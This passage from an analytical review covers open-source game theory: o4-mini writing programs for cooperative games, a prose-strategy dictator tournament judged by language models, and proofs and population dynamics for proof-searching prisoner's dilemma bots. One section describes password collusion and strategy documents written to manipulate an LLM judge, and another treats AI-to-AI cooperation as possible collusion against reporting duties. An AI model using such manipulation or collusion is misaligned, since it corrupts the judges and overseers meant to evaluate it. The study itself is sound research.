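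The experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini and four games. Three of these were small games in which each player picks one of three options and both always get the same reward. The most difficult of them is called the Climbing Game:

| | Second player: 0 | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First player: 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

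Both players do best if both pick option 0, which gives each 11, but this is risky for a player who doesn't know the other's choice. Option 2 has the highest average payoff against a random partner. If both start there and take turns improving their own choices, the second player switches to option 1, which gives each 6, and then the first player does the same, which gives each 7. Neither can now gain by switching alone, so they never reach 11.

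The model's programs got 11 points each from the start. In the published example, both programs always pick option 0, and one contains a comment with a request to the other player to "keep playing 0". The model seems to have picked the best cell from the payoffs, which it might well have done without seeing the other program. The players also don't need to read each other's code to sustain this result, because a player who switches away from option 0 loses at least 11 points even in the ordinary game.

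Reading the partner's code should help more in the Penalty Game, which has two equally good outcomes. Both players get 10 points if one picks option 0 and the other picks option 2, but both lose points if they both pick 0 or both pick 2. The programs reached 10 points each after a single update.

The fourth game, Level-Based Foraging, took place on a five-by-five grid with up to two items of food. Both players had to stand next to an item and pick it up at the same moment, and they were rewarded for being quick. Some games came close to the best known result of about 0.554, but the average varied a lot and fell in the later updates. Some updates produced programs that crashed. The procedure returned the pair from the sixteenth update.

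These two programs use the partner's last five moves to predict which item it is heading for. Access to the code was supposed to replace this kind of inference from past behaviour. Each program also picks its target partly at random on every turn, so the partners can easily set off towards different items, which may explain some of the instability.

The study compared these results only with the best possible or best known rewards. It didn't include another learning method or a version in which the model couldn't see the partner's program, so it doesn't show how much reading the code helped. The players had no reason to deceive or exploit each other in any of the games. The prisoner's dilemma appears only in an appendix, which proves that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

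### A tournament of prose strategies

Glass studied a game in which players benefit from exploiting their opponents, and he used no code. He argues that someone entering an open-source tournament today would submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary. The program's choice would then depend on the summary, so the players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies in the first place.

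His Open-Strategy Dictator Game is based on the dictator game from experimental economics, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Here, the dictator can either share 60 units equally or take them all. A language model acting as judge receives the rules and both players' documents, applies the dictator's document to this recipient, and answers "share" or "take". Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the resulting 81 decisions.

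A player who receives *v* units gets ln(1 + *v*) points, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit adds fewer points than the one before. A dictator gets ln 61 ≈ 4.11 points by taking and ln 31 ≈ 3.43 by sharing, a difference of 0.68. The recipient gets 3.43 points if the dictator shares and ln 1 = 0 otherwise, so being shared with once makes up for the points a player loses by sharing about five times.

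Each pair of strategies meets twice, with the roles reversed. Over the two rounds, each player gets 6.87 points if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. The two rounds together are a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gives up 0.68 points to provide 3.44. This is a smaller sacrifice than in the first section's version, where a player gives up one point to provide three.

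The nine documents contain only about 500 words in total. The table lists them in the order in which they finished.

| | Strategy | When it shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirror | if the recipient would share with Mirror |
| 2 | Cooperation coalition | if the recipient shares only with cooperative strategies; takes from selfish and "overly generous" ones |
| 3 | Chivalry | if the recipient would share with someone who always shares |
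| 4 | Conditional cooperator | if the recipient follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation |
| 5 | Anti-exploiter | if the recipient seems kind or cooperative, and not only to its own copies |
| 6 | Universalizability | if copies of the recipient would share with each other |
| 7 | Intelligence | if the recipient's decisions depend on its opponent in a way that is hard to program |
| 8 | Generous | always |
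| 9 | Selfish | never |

Generous and Selfish are prose versions of CooperateBot and DefectBot. Mirror has the same aim as FairBot and MimicBot, and Chivalry applies the same test as the 2013 sample entry.

### Decisions and scores

In the next table, S means the row's strategy shared with the column's strategy, and T means the row's strategy took everything.

| Dictator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Score |
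|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mirror | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 59.06 |
| 2 Cooperation coalition | S | S | T | S | T | T | T | T | T | 59.01 |
| 3 Chivalry | S | T | S | T | S | S | T | S | T | 57.65 |
| 4 Conditional cooperator | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T | 56.30 |
| 5 Anti-exploiter | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 55.62 |
| 6 Universalizability | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | 55.62 |
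| 7 Intelligence | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T | 52.86 |
| 8 Generous | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | 48.08 |
| 9 Selfish | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | 40.43 |

A strategy that took nine times and never received a share would score 9 × 4.11 = 37.00. Each share it gives lowers the score by 0.68, and each share it receives raises the score by 3.43. Selfish gave no shares and received one, from Generous, while Mirror gave eight and received eight.

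The coalition gave five fewer shares than Mirror, which saved it 3.38 points, but received one fewer, which lost it 3.43. Mirror's lead of 0.05 points therefore depends on the size of the endowment. If the dictator had started with 56 units instead of 60 and all the decisions had stayed the same, the coalition would have won, because receiving one share would have added slightly fewer points than giving five would have subtracted.

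The gap between the conditional strategies and Selfish is much larger. Selfish did no better than the coalition against any opponent, and it did worse against the three strategies that exchanged shares with the coalition. Strategies that refused to share did poorly in this pool because seven of its nine members checked what kind of strategy they faced.

### Whether to punish or protect Generous

The coalition and Chivalry both take from Selfish and share with Mirror, but they take from each other because they disagree about Generous.

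The coalition takes from Generous to keep it at a disadvantage even when no player in the population always takes. Otherwise, Generous would earn as much as the strategies that check their opponents, and nothing would stop it from spreading. Each Generous player would then give 3.43 points to any Selfish player that appeared.

Chivalry also discourages takers by punishing those that exploit Generous. A strategy gains 0.68 points by taking from Generous but loses 3.43 points when Chivalry withholds a share in response. Exploiting Generous players therefore raises a strategy's total score only if there are more than about five of them for every Chivalry player. The tournament had one of each. The coalition, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence had all taken from Generous. Chivalry took from all three, and only the coalition retaliated.

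When the coalition and Chivalry meet, each gets 2.76 points less than it would if both shared. Glass notes that two conditionally cooperative strategies with moral aims can still fail to cooperate because of how they treat a third party. He also points out that the loss is unusually large because the dictator must either share equally or take everything. A dictator who could divide the 60 units freely might show disapproval by keeping 40 and giving 20. This would reduce the two players' combined points by 0.11, compared with 2.76 if the dictator took everything.

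### How well the judge read the documents

Glass argues that a model's judgement can replace proof and tolerates differences in wording, but results in occasional misreadings. His table allows a partial test of this, because three strategies depend on decisions that the table also records. Mirror must predict how each recipient would treat Mirror, Chivalry must predict how the recipient would treat Generous, and Universalizability must predict how the recipient would treat a copy of itself. There are 25 such predictions, excluding two cases in which a decision would be compared with itself. All 25 match the decisions the judge made when the recipient was the dictator.

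This is good evidence that the judge was consistent, but weaker evidence that different players could understand each other, because a single model made both the predictions and the decisions. In a real encounter, each player might rely on a different model.

Glass also had two other models judge all 81 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, and the two agreed with each other on 76. On each of the five disputed decisions, two of the three models gave the answer in the table. A safety filter blocked eight of the requests to Claude Fable 5, all involving Chivalry's harmless document, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead.

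The agreement is less impressive than it looks because many of the decisions were easy. Eighteen were for Generous and Selfish, which ignore the recipient. In another seven, a conditional strategy had to decide about Selfish, whose entire document is "I always TAKE". The models' five disagreements were all among the remaining 56 decisions, or about 9 per cent of the harder cases.

Such disagreements can change the ranking considerably. As dictators, Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability all made the same nine decisions. The other strategies also treated them alike, except that the coalition shared with Mirror and took from the other two. This explains the whole gap of 3.43 points between Mirror in first place and the other two in joint fifth. Both decisions to take were among the five on which the models disagreed. If the coalition had shared with either strategy, that strategy would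 have tied with Mirror for first place.

The right answer is unclear. Anti-exploiter and Universalizability both took from Selfish, so they weren't generous to everyone. But both shared with the coalition even though it took from them, and under its document, the coalition should share only when it has to in order to get a share in return. The document supports the original judge's decision but is vague enough that another reader could disagree.

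What a program does doesn't depend on who reads it, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could run each strategy and mark the models' predictions. A prose strategy does whatever its judge decides, so a judge can misread the author's intention, but there is no separate behaviour to check its reading against. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation also has no counterpart here. Nobody exploited Mirror in this tournament, but that depended on the judge reading every document as its author meant it.

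A strategy also loses more from being misread than from misreading others. It loses 0.68 points when it wrongly shares as dictator and 3.43 when another dictator wrongly takes from it. An author therefore has more to gain from making a document easy to understand than from refining its rule for classifying others.

The tournament only indirectly supports the claim that rewording a strategy doesn't change how a model judges it. Mirror and Conditional cooperator describe reciprocity in quite different words and still share with each other, whereas two CliqueBots with such different texts would defect. But the published results don't include a test of rewording one of the documents and judging it again, which would be easy with 500 words of strategies.

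### Conditions with two consistent answers

When Mirror plays a copy of itself, each shares if the other would, so the document allows both to share or both to take. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, and two MimicBots cooperate because each has a small chance of cooperating immediately. Mirror's document includes nothing similar to settle the result, so the judge has to choose between the two.

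Glass prints the judge's reasoning for a match between Mirror and Universalizability, which leads to the same problem:

1. Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with Mirror.
2. Universalizability would share with Mirror if copies of Mirror would share with each other.
3. Copies of Mirror could consistently either share or take. The judge decided that they would share, because Mirror is "cooperative in nature" and tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other.

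Glass agrees that logic alone doesn't settle the third step. He defends the answer as what Mirror's author most likely intended, since a strategy written to reward reciprocity would otherwise punish other reciprocators. All three models must have chosen sharing in these matches, because none of the disputed decisions involved Mirror.

Mirror finished first because of this choice. If the judge had decided that both players take when Mirror meets its copy and when it meets Universalizability, Mirror would have scored 53.54 and finished fifth. Its author could have removed the ambiguity by adding one sentence, such as a rule to share whenever both answers are consistent. Chivalry doesn't need such a rule, because its decision depends on how the recipient would treat a player that always shares, and that player shares regardless of what others do.

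### Secret handshakes and attempts to sway the judge

A group of authors could easily use an unusual phrase as a password by including it in all their prose strategies and telling the judge to share only with documents that contain it. In 2013, one participant suggested a similar scheme that used a number. Glass banned such collusion, so the tournament doesn't show how well honest strategies would do against a team.

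He also gives a formal definition meant to identify strategies that react to labels, style or keywords rather than behaviour. A strategy passes if it treats any two equivalent opponents alike. But he counts two opponents as equivalent only if every strategy in the pool treats them alike, so no strategy in the pool can fail, even one that uses a password. A useful definition would have to compare only what opponents do as dictators. The coalition fails by that standard because it treats Mirror and Anti-exploiter differently.

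A more serious danger is a document that influences the judge directly. When Glass invited people on LessWrong to submit strategies, the judge was then Claude Sonnet 4.5. One commenter expected the contest to become adversarial prompt-writing, won by the document that could make any model reading it favour its author, whatever the opponent's strategy required. The commenter suggested using programs instead. Glass replied that he reviewed the entries by hand and rejected clear attempts to influence the judge. He thought programs were unworkable because a program complex enough to analyse others is itself too difficult to analyse.

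The published prompt also includes some protection against manipulation. It instructs the judge to follow only the dictator's strategy, and it presents the recipient's document as numbered lines, presumably so that the judge treats the text as data and not as instructions. None of the nine documents contains an attempt to manipulate the judge, so the results don't show how well these precautions work.

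Manual review would also miss subtler attempts. Anti-exploiter shares with strategies that could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. An author could write warmly about fairness and then define a fair player so narrowly that the strategy takes from nearly everyone. Such a document contains no improper instructions to the judge, so a reviewer would have no clear reason to reject it. Mirror would be harder to fool because it depends on what the recipient would actually do, but the judge still has to work that out from the same text.

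### Other payoffs and other opponents

Glass tested whether his conclusions depended on the logarithmic payoffs by varying how many points a share was worth. In a simulated population, strategies that shared conditionally did best whenever half the endowment was worth more than half as many points as all of it. That condition holds for any player who values each additional unit less than the one before. When half the endowment was worth less than half as many points, Selfish took over. If points are proportional to the units received, half the endowment is worth exactly half as many points, and two players gain nothing overall by sharing with each other.

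All these calculations use the same 81 decisions, so they can't show what would happen if the judge read the documents differently or the players faced other opponents. The choice of opponents matters a great deal in a pool of nine. As with modal agents, no strategy is best against every possible opponent, which Glass acknowledges.

The opponents do not include one like Quinn's 2013 entry, which cooperated only with CooperateBots and so could exploit programs that tested how it treated a CooperateBot. A document with the rule "share only with strategies that always share" would do the same to Chivalry. The judge would find that this strategy shares with Generous, so Chivalry would share with it, but the strategy would take everything when it was the dictator. Mirror would avoid this because it checks how the strategy treats Mirror itself.

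## Which programs spread in a population, and how much they need to see

A round robin gives every entry equal weight, however badly it plays. In a population where successful programs become more common, weak ones disappear, and a program's success soon depends on how it does against other successful programs. Duclaux and colleagues calculated which of eight programs would spread in such a population, using the payoffs from the first section. They then repeated the calculation for programs with only partial information about their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had asked a similar question about instructions to a language model, but with estimated rather than proven payoffs.

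### The eight programs

| | Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CooperateBot | always |
| 2 | DefectBot | never |
| 3 | TitForTatBot | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| 4 | DBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| 5 | OBot | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| 6 | EBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot |
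| 7 | DupocBot | if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| 8 | CupodBot | unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

Programs 3 to 6 run their opponent against simple stand-ins. MirrorBot, one of EBot's stand-ins, is a MimicBot without the random chance of stopping. Matches last a single turn, so TitForTatBot, despite its name, has no past moves to copy. It uses the same rule as the sample entry in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, Mennen's announcement of the 2013 contest.

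Duclaux and colleagues transcribed some of the programs from that contest. DBot, OBot and EBot are probably among them, because *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists the entries by letter, with skepsci's as D, caa's as O and Devin Bayer's as E. Two comments on the results also support this. BloodyShrimp wondered why entry O would check that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and then copy the opponent's move against DefectBot, which is what OBot does. Another participant said their own entry cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, as DBot does.

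Critch and colleagues introduced DupocBot and CupodBot. In pseudocode, with *k* as the limit on proof length, DupocBot is:

```
DupocBot(opponent):
    search all proofs of at most k symbols for one that
        opponent cooperates with DupocBot
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

DupocBot is FairBot with a limited search. Nobody can exploit it either, and two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. But by Löb's theorem, two copies of CupodBot each prove that the other defects, and both defect, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot.

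The table shows each program's move against every program in the library, using the numbers above. The last column gives the program's total if it plays all eight once, including its own copy.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 7 |
| 2 DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 6 |
| 3 TitForTatBot | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C | 13 |
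| 4 DBot | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | 0 |
| 5 OBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 11 |
| 6 EBot | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C | 7 |
| 7 DupocBot | C | D | C | D? | D | D? | C | D | 15 |
| 8 CupodBot | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | 7 |

### Proofs of the results

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Language models produced most of the 159,000 lines, but Lean's checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whoever wrote it. A sceptical reader still has to check that the definitions describe the intended game, but only ten are essential. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar Lean library with nine programs and manually written proofs.

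One of the results, that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, settles a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. The argument is short:

1. If someone exchanges C and D throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two moves alike.
2. Exchanging C and D in the code of both players therefore doesn't affect whether their searches succeed. It only reverses both players' moves.
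3. This exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The players in the match are the same two as before, so CupodBot's move must be the opposite of DupocBot's.
4. One of them therefore exploits the other. DupocBot can't be the victim, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The two question marks in the table stand for DupocBot's moves against DBot and EBot, which both cooperate with it. DBot cooperates because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The search does fail, because DefectBot never cooperates, but the proof that it fails must also fit within *k* symbols.

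This is difficult because a contradiction in the proof system would make everything provable, including DefectBot's cooperation. If DupocBot found the proof it needs, there would also be a proof, about *k* symbols long, that the system contains no contradiction of about that length. Logicians apparently don't know whether such short proofs exist. PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system to avoid the version of this problem that has no limit on proof length.

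In their main calculations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof doesn't fit and that DupocBot defects. The failed search helps DupocBot, which gets 3 points instead of 2 from each of the two programs. If the search succeeded, DupocBot's total in the table would fall from 15 to 13, the same as TitForTatBot's.

The Lean proofs establish what DupocBot's search would find, and nobody ran the program to obtain these results. For DupocBot's mutual cooperation with CooperateBot and with its own copy, the proofs show only that this happens once *k* is large enough, without giving a threshold. The calculations also leave out the search's running time, which would be impractically long.

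### The equilibria

A player can choose one program or pick at random from several. Duclaux and colleagues used software to find every equilibrium of the game in which both players must choose from the library. There are infinitely many, all mixtures of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three groups.

| Result | Strategies that each player can use | Extreme equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | DupocBot; 1/3 DupocBot and 2/3 CooperateBot; 1/3 DupocBot and 2/3 TitForTatBot; 1/9 DupocBot, 2/3 CooperateBot and 2/9 TitForTatBot | 16 |
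| Both cooperate with probability 11/18 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 |
| Both always defect | DefectBot; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 4 |

In the first group, each player can use any of the four strategies regardless of what the other uses, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Similarly, the third group has 2 × 2 = 4.

The fractions in the first group are the thresholds beyond which exploitation would score higher than cooperation. If an opponent picks CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise, a DefectBot averages 2/3 × 3 = 2 points, the same as cooperating, and it would do better if CooperateBot were any more likely. DefectBot can't exploit TitForTatBot either, but OBot can. Against the fourth strategy, DefectBot and OBot both average exactly 2 points, and only one ninth of the mixture needs to be DupocBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both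 players choose DupocBot with at least this probability, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

In the middle equilibrium, the three programs do equally well for different reasons:

| | Against CooperateBot (1/2) | Against OBot (1/3) | Against EBot (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 + 2/3 − 1/6 = 3/2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1/2 = 3/2 |
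| EBot | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 3/2 |

EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot and OBot cooperate with each other. None of the other five programs would average more than 3/2 against this mixture of the three, so neither player can gain by switching.

Both programs cooperate when two CooperateBots meet (probability 1/4), when a CooperateBot meets an OBot in either order (1/3), or when two EBots meet (1/36), for a total probability of 11/18. One program exploits the other with probability 5/18, and both defect with probability 1/9.

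### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study which equilibria a population would reach, since the list of equilibria doesn't show this. In these dynamics, a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the program's payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Suppose half the population are CooperateBots and half are DefectBots. A CooperateBot meets each type half the time and averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points, while a DefectBot averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The population average is 1, so the DefectBots' share initially grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. DefectBot averages one point more than CooperateBot in any mixture of the two, so it takes over completely.

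If DupocBots replace the CooperateBots, a DupocBot averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1 point and a DefectBot gets 0. DupocBot's share now grows at 0.25, and it outscores DefectBot in any mixture of the two. But a DupocBot earns points only when it meets another DupocBot, so its lead is tiny when DupocBots are rare. If they make up one program in a thousand, each averages 0.002 points, so their share grows very slowly at first.

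Duclaux and colleagues started with 1,000 random mixtures of all eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent. It was the only survivor in 8 runs, survived alongside either CooperateBot or TitForTatBot in 37, and survived alongside both in 955. The three programs that probably came from the 2013 contest died out every time.

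Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but it is easy to disrupt, because a DupocBot in a population of DefectBots loses nothing against them and gains 2 points whenever it meets another DupocBot. DupocBots can also disrupt the middle equilibrium, since a DupocBot averages 3/2 against that mixture and so does no worse than the programs already there. Once DupocBots are a noticeable share of the population, they do better than the original programs, because they earn 2 points from each other while the original programs average only 5/6 against them.

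The cooperative populations stop changing once only DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot are left, since all three then earn 2 points in every match. In a real population, chance could still change their shares, and new programs could arrive. If CooperateBots happened to make up more than two thirds of the population, a few new DefectBots could start to spread. A population of only DupocBots would be safe, because no program in the library could earn more than DupocBot.

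### Other libraries

Duclaux and colleagues also tried three other libraries. Removing CupodBot made no difference, and all 1,000 populations again reached full cooperation. As a harder test, they added two troll programs to the original eight. Each troll cooperates with every program except the one it is named after. DupocTrollBot gives 3 points to a DefectBot and nothing to a DupocBot, which counteracts DupocBot's usual advantage. With the trolls, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

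The largest library added two more proof-searching programs. One, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It makes the same moves as DupocBot against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise CIMCIC and so cooperates with it. All the populations then reached full cooperation again, and CIMCIC survived in every one. Reciprocity was therefore less vulnerable to DupocTrollBot when two differently written programs used it.

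The answer to the open question about proof length has a slightly larger effect. If DupocBot finds its proofs about DBot and EBot in the original library, it cooperates with both, and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear. In that case, 95.9 per cent of the populations end in full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection at the end, probably because DupocBot recovers slowly once it becomes rare.

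These checks cover only a few of the programs someone could enter. Duclaux and colleagues argue that the library doesn't need to be much larger, because adding programs that always do worse than some other program can't change the equilibria. But that argument doesn't apply to every missing program. For example, the library has no random players, although they made up a fifth of the field in 2013.

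PrudentBot is missing too, although Duclaux and colleagues worked out how a version with limited proof length would play. If proofs that a search fails are too long for the limit, it defects against DupocBot and its own copy. If they fit, it cooperates with both and still exploits CooperateBot. In that case, it would average more than 2 points against any mixture of DupocBots and CooperateBots, so those mixtures would no longer be equilibria. CooperateBot may therefore survive in most of the simulations only because they lack a competent exploiter.

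A library also excludes small changes to a program. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, t Napel and Müller, 2026) uses a continuous model instead. Each player chooses a list of numerical parameters, and its behaviour can depend on the opponent's parameters.

### Programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation between AI systems as possible collusion, for instance when one system is supposed to report on another, so they think a designer might want to limit transparency.

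In the model of partial transparency, a program receives a list of probabilities for the eight programs in the library instead of its opponent's code. Each listed program's probability is proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is its distance from the actual opponent, so programs that resemble the opponent more closely have higher probabilities. The list identifies the opponent almost with certainty when *T* is close to 0, and makes all eight programs almost equally likely when *T* is very large.

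The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.48 provides about 1.4 bits. That leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be with three equally likely programs.

A program also has a caution level. It adds up the probabilities of the programs on its list that it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. Suppose DupocBot's list gives probability 0.7 to DupocBot, 0.2 to CooperateBot and 0.1 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 0.9, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.95. At 0.8, DefectBot could exploit it, which could never happen with full transparency.

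At a transparency level of 0, every opponent produces the same list. Switching to a program that defects therefore doesn't change the opponent's move, so defecting is always better. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent learns, the only possible results (when players don't randomise) are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection.

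Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency level of 0.47, both players defect in every equilibrium. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and all the simulated populations reach it. Other caution levels have similar thresholds, which the table gives for two measures of the distance between programs. Behavioural distance is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves. Code distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

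| Caution level | Threshold with behavioural distance | Threshold with code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the programs are less cautious, information about code is enough for cooperation at lower transparency than information about behaviour, but the reverse is true at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9. This is possible because the same amount of information can distinguish different programs depending on whether it is about code or behaviour. OBot and DefectBot, for instance, are much less alike in code than in behaviour. They make the same move against seven of the eight programs, so a behavioural list about one always gives a fairly high probability to the other.

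The definitions imply that, when programs use behavioural distance, the threshold between 0.47 and 0.48 is where DupocBot stops exploiting TitForTatBot. At 0.48, the list for an opponent that is really a TitForTatBot gives about 65 per cent to TitForTatBot, 11 per cent each to EBot and DupocBot, 4 per cent each to CooperateBot and DBot, and the remaining 5 per cent to the other three. DupocBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, CooperateBot and its own copy, whose shares total just over 80 per cent, so it cooperates. At 0.47, the total is just under 80 per cent, so DupocBot defects while TitForTatBot cooperates.

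At a transparency level of 0.48, two TitForTatBots are in equilibrium. OBot would exploit them under full transparency, but at this level the list for OBot gives about 25 per cent to DefectBot, so TitForTatBot isn't confident enough to cooperate with OBot. Two DupocBots still defect against each other at 0.48, because the programs that DupocBot would cooperate with make up only about 73 per cent of the list. They start to cooperate at about 0.58. Full cooperation requires DupocBot when programs see everything, but the simpler TitForTatBot sustains it at the threshold.

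This example also shows that the thresholds depend heavily on the rule for using the list. If the transparency level is above 0, the actual opponent has the highest probability on the list, because no other program in the library is at distance 0 from it. A program that assumed the most likely opponent was the real one would play as if it had full access to the code, even at a level of 0.01. The thresholds therefore apply to programs that use the caution rule, and a cleverer program might need much less information.

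The bottom row of the table also follows from the rule. At a caution level of 1, DupocBot cooperates only if it would cooperate with every program that has any chance of being the opponent. Below full transparency, those programs always include DefectBot.

The pattern has exceptions. With behavioural distance, populations never settle in three short ranges of transparency below the threshold. At a caution level of 0.9, for example, this happens at transparencies between 0.34 and 0.37. CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot each become common in turn, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches on average.

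The open question about proof length matters more here than with full transparency. If DupocBot can find its proofs about DBot and EBot, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and return as it increases further.
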